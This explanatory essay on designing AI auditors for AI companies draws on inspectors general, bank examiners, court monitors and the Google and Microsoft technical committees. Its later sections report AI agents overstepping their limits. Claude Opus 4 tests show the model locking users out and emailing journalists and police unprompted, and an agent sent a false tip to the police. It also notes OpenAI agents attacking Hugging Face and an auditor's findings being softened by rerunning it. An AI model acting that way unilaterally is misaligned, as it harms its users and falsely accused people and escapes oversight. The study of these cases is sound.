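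None of this required dismissing an inspector general. An AI auditor would also depend on shared services, probably more of them, because it needs computing power whenever it runs. If the audited company supplies that power, it can stop the audit by declining to renew an account. Paying a year in advance and keeping a published archive on someone else's servers would be cheap protection.

### What inspectors general achieve

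Inspectors general usually present their results in dollars. Their council announced more than $25 billion in potential savings for fiscal year 2017 and more than $90 billion for 2023. Their combined budgets in 2023 were about $3.5 billion. Most of the announced savings have not been recovered, so the figures don't show the actual return.

One large category is the "questioned cost". By law, an inspector general can question a cost because it may have broken a rule, seems unnecessary or lacked paperwork at the time of the audit. It becomes a "disallowed cost" only if the agency's management agrees. The agency must then try to recover the money, and may write some of it off.

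Suppose an inspector general questions $100 million in grants in a hypothetical audit. The agency finds the missing receipts for $40 million and shows that another $20 million was spent properly. It disallows the remaining $40 million and recovers $25 million of it. An official could truthfully report either $100 million in questioned costs or $25 million in recoveries from the same audit.

A second category covers estimates of what an agency could save by following an inspector general's recommendations that "funds be put to better use". The agency may never save this money, and the estimates are hard to check because they depend on what it would otherwise have spent.

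Another common measure is the share of recommendations that agencies carry out. GAO typically finds that agencies have carried out around three-quarters of its recommendations after four years. Inspectors general must also list the recommendations that agencies haven't finished carrying out, so readers can work out similar shares for individual agencies. Agencies are supposed to decide how to respond to an inspector general's recommendation within six months and finish acting on it within a year.

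However, the legal definition of "final action" includes a decision by management that no action is necessary, so an agency can close a recommendation without changing anything. The inspector general must report any significant decision of this kind that they disagree with. The share also depends on what the auditor recommends. If 90 recommendations concern missing forms and ten concern dangerous failures, an agency that fixes only the forms will score 90%.

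Neither measure shows whether the agency does its job better. The Partnership for Public Service compares these measures to counting the people who attend a job training program without asking how many later find work. Some inspectors general do examine outcomes. In 2018, for example, the Labor Department's inspector general concluded that Job Corps, a training program for young people, could not demonstrate that it had helped participants find meaningful jobs related to their training.

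Individual investigations better show what an inspector general can contribute. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The team examined more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 people and found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to the surveillance court. It then compared the factual claims in 29 other applications with the files meant to support them. The FBI could not find the files for four applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, although the Justice Department later judged very few of these serious enough to matter.

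That result can't be measured in dollars, and the number of errors alone would exaggerate it. An AI agent could probably have checked all of the FBI's applications from that year instead of 29, and flagged the missing files on the first day. People would still have done the interviews and decided which errors were serious.

Companies that sell AI auditors will be tempted to advertise the number of problems their agents find, since software can produce findings at almost no cost. A customer would learn more from how many of those findings people confirmed and whether the same problems came back the following year. Even those figures don't measure how often staff follow the rules because they know someone will check.

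### Examiners with desks inside the bank

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners. In the United States, these examiners work for regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They rate the bank from 1 to 5, and a poor rating can block a merger. If the bank does not fix a serious problem, the regulator can fine it, order it to change or ban an executive from the industry.

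METR's staff are similarly close to the company but have none of these powers, because they are there by agreement. Unlike bank examiners, though, they can publish. Examiners' ratings and reports are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn whether an examiner was too lenient until the bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's own review. Examiners had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

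### Capture at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of Wall Street's largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff, one of whom said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim described a culture in which people feared contradicting their bosses, weakened their findings to reach consensus and deferred to the banks.

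The New York Fed reorganized its supervision and hired specialists who were supposed to be more willing to speak up. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Senior colleagues disagreed and pressed for a softer finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months.

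Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one, the senior Fed official at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The official planned to challenge Goldman about it but raised the matter only mildly when the two sides met.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had dismissed Segarra purely for poor performance. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden, who makes sure a building is safe, rather than to a police officer. Courts dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the Fed's guidance did not count as a law or regulation under the whistleblower statute, and they never decided whether she had been right about Goldman.

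Beim's report is stronger evidence of capture than the recordings, because the New York Fed commissioned it and the Fed's own employees described the problem. The recordings show how deference can sound in practice, but they cover one team, and journalists chose the excerpts. A polite question may also be a sensible way to get information from a bank that an examiner has to work with for years.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) suggests that bank examiners' leniency depends on whom they work for. It compares state and federal examiners who take turns inspecting the same US banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study found little sign that examiners' hopes of a job at a bank explained the difference. State regulators' concern for the local economy and their smaller resources seemed more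 important. Most of the banks were smaller ones without resident examiners, so the study does not show how working inside a bank affects an examiner.

Moving examiners between banks might keep them from getting too close to any one bank, but it can also mean losing what they know about it. In 2014 the Fed's inspector general reviewed the Fed's supervision of the JPMorgan Chase office whose trades had lost more than $6 billion two years earlier. New York Fed staff had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. The inspector general partly blamed a 2011 reorganization, which had moved people who knew about those risks.

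### What carries over from the banks

An AI auditor does not socialize with the staff or hope to work for the company, so some causes of capture disappear. It may still pick up the company's point of view from what it reads, as METR found when its analysis agents adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. Rotation should be easier with software than with people, because a new agent can start every week and read its predecessor's notes, but those notes could pass on assumptions as well as knowledge. A reasonable compromise would be to give some agents the notes and others only the original records, then have a person compare their findings.

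The pressure that Segarra described would apply more directly to an AI auditor, since it came from senior colleagues at the regulator and not from Goldman. An AI auditor would have human supervisors too. Instead of arguing with it for weeks or dismissing it, they could change its instructions and run it again until the finding was softer.

Software makes that kind of pressure easier to document. Segarra needed a hidden recorder to show how colleagues had discussed the bank. An AI auditor's log could include every draft and the name of anyone who changed its instructions, as long as the auditor's supervisors could not delete entries. A reviewer could then see when a finding went from "serious" to "minor" and ask the person responsible why.

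## What do court-imposed compliance monitors show?

A *compliance monitor* is an outside person or firm that a court order or settlement places in a company, normally for a few years, to check that the company keeps its obligations. A company usually gets a monitor after it has done something wrong, while inspectors general and bank examiners oversee organizations whether or not they have. The company pays the monitor and seldom wants one, so the record of monitors gives some idea of how a company might treat an AI auditor imposed on it.

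### Who appoints the monitor

A judge can order a monitor after a company loses a case. The two sides can also agree to one in a *consent decree*, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Prosecutors and a company can agree on a monitor as part of a guilty plea or a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions. A regulator may instead order the company to hire an outside assessor.

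| Type | Who selects | Who sets the scope | Who receives the reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court appointee | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominees | The court's judgment or injunction | The court, the plaintiffs or both | Microsoft, Apple, Google |
| Monitor agreed with prosecutors | Prosecutors, from candidates the company proposes | The agreement | Prosecutors and usually the company | HSBC, Glencore, Binance |
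| Assessor under a regulator's order | The company, with the regulator's approval | The order | The regulator and the company | Facebook |

People often use "monitor" for all of these. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's police reform guide, *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, applies the word to any third party who checks a state or local government's compliance with a settlement, even one titled auditor or consultant. But the types differ in ways that affect how they should work. Smith cites earlier research by Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, who thinks no single set of rules on confidentiality or the court's role would suit them all. An assessor the company chose also has more reason to please it than one a judge chose, as the experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests.

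### Microsoft's Technical Committee

A 2002 antitrust judgment required Microsoft to disclose how Windows communicates with other software, so that competitors could make products that worked with it. Because lawyers could not easily tell whether the technical documentation was good enough, the judgment set up a Technical Committee of "experts in software design and programming" and required Microsoft to pay for it.

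*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee worked on site, interviewed employees, read source code and tested products. The committee also turned the judgment's broad wording into benchmarks that engineers could measure. At an AI company, a similar committee might turn a requirement for "adequate records" into a test in which an outside engineer tries to repeat a safety evaluation using only the records.

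The committee also attended two-day meetings on Microsoft's campus, where the company reported on staff training, complaints and licensing (Department of Justice, *Joint Status Report*, 2003). The committee could compare Microsoft's account with the code, whereas an overseer who attended only those meetings would have depended on that account.

Even so, Microsoft was slow to fix the problems the committee found. In a 2006 filing, the Department of Justice and its fellow plaintiffs were concerned that the company could not use the committee's work to improve its documentation quickly enough. The two sides extended this part of the judgment from November 2007 to November 2009, with an option for three more years, and extended the committee members' terms to match (Department of Justice). The judgment expired in May 2011 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends*,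 2011).

An AI auditor could make this mismatch worse by finding problems much faster than a company can fix them. Suppose it finds 1,000 gaps in a company's safety records in its first week, and staff can fix 20 a week. The repairs would take 50 weeks, so an order that ended after six months would leave nearly half unfinished. A fixed end date is fair to the company, but a court should be able to extend it while specific problems remain.

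Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success, but the 2006 filings give a more mixed picture, and two of the paper's nine contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, companies that could gain from strict enforcement against Google. A monitor can also establish that a company obeyed an order without establishing whether the order was useful. Compliance did not revive Netscape, the competitor best known from the case. Its browser had more than 90% of the market in the mid-1990s and less than 1% by the end of 2006, although it had lost most of that share before the committee existed.

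### A similar committee at Google

In December 2025 a federal court ordered Google to share search data with competitors and license some of its technology to them, after finding that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The judgment lasts six years and creates a five-member Technical Committee. This puts a court-appointed body inside a leading AI developer, but its job is to check competition in search, not the safety of Google's models.

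Arranging the work took up much of the committee's first few months. PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department and the states wanted full-time members paid like senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google wanted part-time members on terms closer to those of expert witnesses.

According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the court appointed the committee's first three members on January 21, 2026, but they could not fully start until March 30 because the parties were still negotiating agreements on services, confidentiality and legal protection. On April 2 the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's advice on security standards, a list of relevant laws and an interview with one knowledgeable employee. The committee had received none of these by May 4. Google had sent a draft agreement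 on source code access in mid-April, but nobody had signed it.

This is the plaintiffs' account, and it also contains examples of cooperation. On April 27, the committee demanded documents about Google's licensing agreements, and Google produced a first batch four days later. The judge had expected the set-up to take a year.

Another dispute concerned what Google could see. According to a May filing by the Department of Justice (2026), the judgment lets Google challenge the committee's recommendations in court, but the committee relies partly on confidential information from other companies. Google can't easily rebut evidence it hasn't read, but competitors may not be candid if Google can read their complaints. May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, reported that the judge thought Google deserved more information about the committee and expected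 future disputes to end "very quickly".

An AI auditor could start reading within minutes of getting access, but negotiating that access would probably take as long as it does for a human monitor. The parties should agree on terms for confidentiality and source code before the auditor's term begins. Otherwise, a company could use up part of the term by negotiating slowly.

### Apple's fight over the monitor's mandate

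In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Its injunction required an external monitor to assess Apple's antitrust compliance program. On October 16, 2013, the judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*).

Apple thought the injunction gave it 90 days before the monitor's work began, while Bromwich, the monitor, alleged that Apple was stalling. Courthouse News reported that Bromwich had proposed a rate of $1,265 an hour and accumulated $138,432 in fees within two weeks. Apple went to court to stop the monitorship. In his first report, which the Department of Justice published, Bromwich wrote that his team had to answer these challenges from late November to early February, more than two months of a two-year appointment, instead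 of interviewing staff and reviewing documents.

The appeals court let the monitorship continue in February 2014 but limited which documents and interviews Bromwich could demand, as described in Constantine Cannon's *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In “Losing” Appellate Challenge*. The court adopted the government's own narrow reading of the injunction, under which Bromwich could assess how Apple taught its staff about antitrust law but not investigate whether they were obeying it.

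Bromwich then tried to "reset" the relationship. In 2015 the appeals court declined to disqualify him, but Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that some of Apple's allegations "give pause" and called a submission Bromwich had made to the court "the opposite of best practice". A monitor who joins the legal fight against a company starts to look like its opponent. An AI auditor's operator could avoid this by leaving arguments about access to the plaintiffs.

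A limit like the one on Bromwich's mandate would matter just as much for an AI auditor. The auditor could confirm that every employee of an AI company had completed a course on the safety rules, yet not be allowed to check whether anyone followed them. A court order appointing an AI auditor should therefore state what the auditor must determine, such as whether staff used any model before it was approved in writing, and list the systems the auditor may search. This would also help protect the company from an open-ended search of its messages.

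The order should also name an outsider to settle disagreements about access, as the FBI's dispute with the Justice Department's inspector general suggests. Until a disagreement is settled, the company could give a third party a sealed copy of the disputed records so that nobody could alter them.

Fees would probably remain a source of conflict too. METR's short investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, and an auditor that follows every lead could use far more. The court would need to set a budget and decide who can increase it.

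### HSBC's sealed report

HSBC, a British bank, entered a $1.9 billion deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over weak controls against money laundering, according to American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, chief executive of the compliance firm Exiger. When a member of the public asked to see Cherkasky's report, Judge John Gleeson ordered its release in January 2016. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed.

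They won in the Second Circuit's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). The public has a right of access to judicial documents, meaning those that help a court do its job. The appeals court held that the monitor's report was not one, because Gleeson had no decision to make that depended on it. It also held that he had intruded on the executive branch by claiming a general power to supervise the agreement. Judge Pooler agreed with the result but asked Congress to give courts explicit power over such agreements, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* noted.

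There are reasonable arguments for and against publishing monitors' reports. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, an essay by Root Martinez, explains that publication could act as a further check on the company, while confidentiality may encourage employees to speak frankly. A detailed report on a bank's weak controls could also help money launderers.

The HSBC case shows that the public does not gain access to a monitor's findings just because the case is on a court's docket. The monitor's report went to the Justice Department, which did not want to release it. If the parties to an agreement want an AI auditor's findings to be public, they should write that into the agreement, because a judge may be unable to add that requirement later.

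### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012, a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls, first in 2013 and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

PwC found that during the two years to February 2017, Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that it was protecting users' information. But according to EPIC, a privacy group that obtained records of the assessments, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly collected Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016. Estimates of the number of people affected eventually reached 87 million.

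In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty. The FTC (2019) alleged that it had used deceptive settings to share people's information with apps their friends had downloaded, and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. PwC's next assessment, which it submitted to Facebook that June, was incomplete, but PwC wrote that if it had finished, it would have found the controls not effective enough (The Hill, *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating, so PwC's change of view doesn't show that its methods had got better at finding hidden problems.

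A report that finds a company's controls satisfactory can be accurate and still miss the harm. Suppose one control requires app developers to accept a policy against selling users' data. An assessor can confirm that all of them accepted it, but someone has to trace the data to find out whether they obeyed it.

An AI auditor could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. It could verify a million acceptances in an afternoon, and its report of 100% compliance would sound convincing. The remedy is to check some outcomes as well. At an AI company, for example, the auditor could confirm that contractors had signed a policy against misuse and also read a sample of their conversations with a model.

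William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". AI could make thorough checks of conduct more affordable, but it could also make paperwork checks so cheap that they replace the thorough ones.

### Whether monitors reduce misconduct

Root Martinez briefly reviews the evidence in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The limited research suggests that companies may commit fewer violations while a monitor is present, but that the effect often fades after the monitor leaves.

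Even the first part of that finding is hard to establish. Companies get monitors because they have behaved badly, and many would probably improve anyway after a scandal, a large fine and a change of leadership. A monitor may also uncover violations that would have stayed hidden, which makes the company look worse. Sealed reports make it harder for researchers to tell these effects apart.

Few companies have monitors, which also limits the evidence. The Justice Department's Fraud Section was overseeing 39 companies at the time of its 2025 annual report, and only six had independent monitors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*. The other 33 reported on themselves. Suppose 30% of such companies would break the law again within five years without a monitor, and a monitor halves that rate. There would be about a 38% chance that none of the six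 monitored companies reoffends (0.85 to the sixth power). If monitors had no effect, the chance would still be about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power). Even if none of the six reoffended, that would therefore be only modest evidence that monitors work.

Root Martinez suspects that the choice of monitor affects the result. Most monitors are lawyers or former prosecutors, even when the company's failure was in engineering or finance. She also argues that a monitor may need to address a company's culture, and gives the example of Volkswagen, whose monitor looked at leadership and internal reporting after the company had cheated on emissions tests for years. An AI auditor might notice signs of a bad culture, such as warnings that nobody answers, but people would have to change it.

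If the benefit does fade when the monitor leaves, an AI auditor might help by staying. Keeping a team of lawyers in a company for ten years would be extremely expensive, but an agent could continue a few of the most useful checks for much less. This would work only if staff believed that someone would act on the agent's findings. The research is about human monitors, who can question an executive in person, so it gives little idea of how much an agent alone would deter anyone.

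### The Justice Department's change of policy

Since 2025 the Justice Department has made monitors harder to impose and easier to remove. In May of that year the head of its Criminal Division issued a memo, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025), that limits monitors to cases where a company cannot be expected to reform without "such heavy-handed intervention". The memo also limits agreements with companies to three years, except in very rare cases, and announces a review of every existing monitorship.

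The other memo, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, lists four things that prosecutors must consider:

- how likely serious misconduct is to happen again
- whether another government body already provides enough oversight
- how good the company's compliance program and culture are at the time of the settlement
- whether the company can test and update its own controls

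For an AI company, the factors prosecutors weigh when deciding whether to require a monitor could conflict. A lack of other government oversight would favour a monitor, but a company with its own AI reviewer could argue that it already tests its controls and doesn't need one. Prosecutors would then have to decide how much to rely on the AI reviewer, which means looking at how often it misses problems and who controls its instructions.

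The memo also sets cost controls. Every settlement with a monitor must cap hourly rates, and the Criminal Division must approve a cost estimate before each phase of work. The company, the monitor and the government must meet at least twice a year. The company influences the choice of monitor by proposing three to five candidates and naming the one it prefers. It must also promise not to employ the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends, which reduces the monitor's incentive to be lenient in the hope of a later job.

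Companies had good reason to complain about the cost. Glencore, a mining and commodities company, paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024 after pleading guilty to bribery and market manipulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. In March 2025, two months before the memos, prosecutors told a court that they were ending Glencore's monitorships early. They also ended monitorships early at the bank NatWest and the medical waste company Stericycle, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*.

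Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, also tried to end its three-year monitorship early. It was discussing a deal to replace its monitor with stricter reporting of its own, according to Blockhead's *Binance in Talks to Remove DOJ Monitor From $4.3 Billion Settlement* (2025). In May 2026 it was still promising to cooperate with an independent monitor, while the US Treasury sought interviews and records about possible sanctions violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

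Guidepost Solutions, which sells monitoring services and so has an interest in this conclusion, argues that the new policy is unlikely to affect civil antitrust cases. Google's Technical Committee is consistent with that view. The Antitrust Division also has its own rules for criminal cases, set out in January 2025 in *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025).

An AI auditor required only by an agreement with prosecutors could be dropped when their priorities change, even if it is working well. A court-ordered auditor should be harder to remove, because the parties would normally need the judge's approval to change the order. The court can still set a date to review whether the auditor is worth its cost.

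### Could a court appoint an AI system?

Current rules are written for monitors who are people or organizations. The Criminal Division's memo calls for a "highly qualified person or entity". Prosecutors interview the candidates and consider their education, licences and reputation. Each candidate must certify in writing that they have no financial interest in the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. A special master, an outsider whom a federal court appoints to help it carry out an order, must also file a sworn statement about conflicts of interest.

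An AI system could write such a statement, but it could not be punished for lying in it. A court is therefore much more likely to appoint a person or firm that uses AI than the AI system itself. In practice, the difference could become small, because the memo counts the monitor's whole team as the monitor and does not require a person to read each document. A firm with three employees could let agents do nearly all of the reading, so the order should specify which findings a person has to confirm.

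The budget rules would need some changes. The memo requires an estimate of the number of staff and their hours, which would reveal little about a team of agents. A more useful estimate would cover the computing cost, the number of records the agents will read and the hours people will spend checking the results.

The rules for staff at Google's committee would also leave gaps. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), both sides proposed to define staff as "any individual hired or engaged" by the committee as an employee or contractor, so an AI agent would count as a tool. The parties want to bar departing staff from working for Google's competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, for a year. That restriction would not stop the committee from using a model made by one of those companies to read Google's source code. The separate confidentiality agreement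 and security plan might prevent this, but it would be safer for the order to name the permitted models and require them to run on machines that their makers cannot access.

The same proposal would protect staff from having to testify about their work for the committee. An AI agent cannot testify, but it can leave a detailed log of everything it read and concluded. Google might want that log to challenge a finding, while a competitor might worry that it contained confidential complaints. A rule about testimony doesn't clearly cover the log, so the court would need to decide in advance who could read it.

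## Who should the auditor report to, and what may it do with a finding?

When a court appoints a compliance monitor, it usually decides who will read the monitor's reports. Most AI companies are not under a court order of this kind, so whoever sets up an AI auditor has to decide who receives its findings and what it may do if nobody responds.

### Choosing a recipient

The attack on Hugging Face shows why an auditor needs to report quickly. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An alert to OpenAI's engineers on the first day might have stopped the attack, while a report to a board that meets every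 three months would have come too late.

But the managers who can act fastest may also be the people whose decision is in question. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Recipient | Speed | Secrecy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Minutes to days | High | Can fix almost anything, but can also bury the finding |
| Board committee | Days to weeks | High | Can overrule or dismiss executives |
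| Independent trust | Days to weeks | Fairly high | Depends on the company's charter and policies |
| Insurer | Weeks, or at the next renewal | Fairly high | Can charge more or refuse cover |
| Regulator | Hours to months | Varies with the law | Can investigate, fine or forbid where the law allows |
| The public | Immediate after publication | None | Can put pressure on all the others |

When six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, they agreed that an independent committee of directors at each company would receive reports from internal and external auditors and make sure the company fixed the problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This gives directors a source of information besides the executives. But directors also have a duty to the company, and they may prefer to keep quiet about a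 danger that falls mainly on outsiders.

An insurer has its own money at stake, and a company that hides a known problem may lose its coverage. However, an insurer has little financial reason to care about harm beyond what it would have to pay. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one.

A published finding is the hardest kind to suppress, but publication can expose secrets. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Cotra objects to relying on opaque judgement because people can't develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. An auditor could partly meet both concerns by publishing the finding and the type of evidence behind it, and giving the full version to a regulator. The agreement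 has to provide for this in advance, because courts have kept compliance monitors' reports sealed.

An auditor can also report to two parties, as inspectors general do. It could send each confirmed finding to management at once, then send the finding and management's reply to an outsider five days later. The second report should go out automatically, so that nobody inside the company has to decide to send it.

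### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be the second recipient. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors, with no equity in the company. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

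On April 29, 2026, the Trust gained two further powers, according to a change log from Anthropic (2026). It can request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust is not known to have requested a review. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic describes these reviews as its own work with METR, so they are not evidence that the Trust requested them. Anthropic could make this clear by listing any requests in its annual *Public Benefit Report*, which already ends with a commentary from the Trust.

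A request from the Trust could give reviewers more freedom than METR had in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. For a review in November, METR could at least disclose any redactions. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is less restrictive for formal reviews. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. However, the policy also allows a review requested by the Trust to be private, and the public might never learn of a private review.

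Requesting a review does not stop a release. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment, and by then staff may have been using the model for weeks.

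The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, so the power to request a review is less secure than the power to elect directors. Knowing when to request a review may be a bigger problem for the trustees. An AI auditor could help by sending them a short list of places where a risk report conflicts with the company's records. The trustees could then request a review of those sections.

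### From flagging a problem to blocking a release

An AI auditor could have any of five powers, from weakest to strongest: flagging a problem, demanding an explanation, notifying an outside body, delaying a decision, or blocking it. There is a reasonable argument for stopping at each one.

An auditor that can only flag a finding sends it to a person and does nothing more. A mistaken flag takes up perhaps ten minutes of that person's time, so this power suits an agent that is often wrong. But the recipient can ignore every flag, and a company under pressure to release a model may do so.

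The auditor may **demand an explanation**, which the company must give in writing by a deadline, but the company still decides what to do. This option suits people who want a record of how managers responded but do not want software to have authority over those managers. Answering can take a lot of staff time. If the auditor sends 100 demands a week and each takes two hours to answer, the company needs five full-time employees to reply. A person should therefore confirm a problem before the auditor demands an answer.

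**Notify an outside body.** If the answer is late or inadequate, the auditor sends the finding to someone management does not control. Management can no longer bury it, but the auditor still can't interfere with the business. If the auditor's power ends here, coercion is left to people with legal authority, whom voters or courts can hold to account. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that AI developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research. Under the proposal, if other safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to block a system, but it would have to persuade a judge before anything stopped.

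An auditor could be allowed to delay a decision briefly so that people have time to check its finding. Some decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, can't be reversed, and a warning may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The cost of delays depends mainly on how often the auditor is wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 records, about 4.5 flags survived the two-stage review for every real problem. If each flag caused a two-day delay that cost $2 million, the delays would cost the company about $9 million for each real problem caught. After only the first stage, there were about 63 flags for every real problem, and the cost would be about $127 million. A delay should end automatically unless a named person extends it, or it could become a permanent block.

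The auditor could be allowed to block a release. A company is most tempted to override a warning when a release is worth the most money, which is an argument for a block that executives can't lift. Such a block makes sense for a few conditions that a simple program can check, such as whether the version a company is about to release is the one it tested. It is much riskier for questions of judgement, where an error could stop an urgent security fix and someone could halt a rival's product by planting false evidence. The company would also have a stronger reason to weaken the auditor.

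Governments can already block models without an auditor. The Center for American Progress notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Officials made that decision, and people could at least criticize them for it.

Given the error rates measured so far, an AI auditor should be able to flag problems on its own, but a person should confirm a finding before the auditor demands an explanation or notifies outsiders. The auditor could also trigger short delays when a clear rule has been broken. People should decide whether to block a model when that decision depends on judgement.

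### When AI systems report wrongdoing on their own initiative

An AI agent doing ordinary work may also come across misconduct and report it without being asked. Anthropic found this in tests described in the Claude Opus 4 system card (May 2025). When researchers gave the model command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test, it wrote to US regulators about faked clinical trial data.

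*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) staged misconduct in a broader range of settings. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task, more tools or a detailed workflow to follow. This makes unprompted reporting an unreliable form of oversight. A company could reduce reporting, perhaps without meaning to, by giving its agents a detailed workflow to follow.

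Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It accepts that reporting to outsiders without authorization could be justified in principle, but tells Claude to essentially rule it out for now, because the model's judgement is not good enough and society has no system for handling such reports.

An incident in July 2026 supports that caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The model was not auditing a company, but the case shows that an agent with internet access can send a false accusation to the authorities long before its developer notices.

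Even a very accurate agent would make many false accusations if enough people used it. Suppose an agent works on 10 million tasks and 100 of them involve a serious crime. If it reports 80% of the crimes and wrongly reports only 0.01% of the innocent tasks, the police receive 80 true reports and about 1,000 false ones.

An agreed channel sets out in advance what the auditor may report, to whom and with what evidence. A person can check the report for these errors before it reaches anyone outside, and the accused can reply. Anthropic's procedure for its own staff would be a useful model. Staff can report possible breaches of the safety framework anonymously and can choose who receives the report, with at least one option being an executive who does not answer to the responsible scaling officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. An AI auditor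 would need a similar alternative for findings about the person who normally reads its reports.

Unprompted reporting could still be useful if everyone on the agreed channel is involved in the wrongdoing. Including an outsider on that channel from the start solves most of this problem without requiring every AI agent to decide for itself when to call the police.

### The law in December 2026

The White House accord is the most immediate commitment to auditing in the United States, but it is voluntary and originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee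 by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

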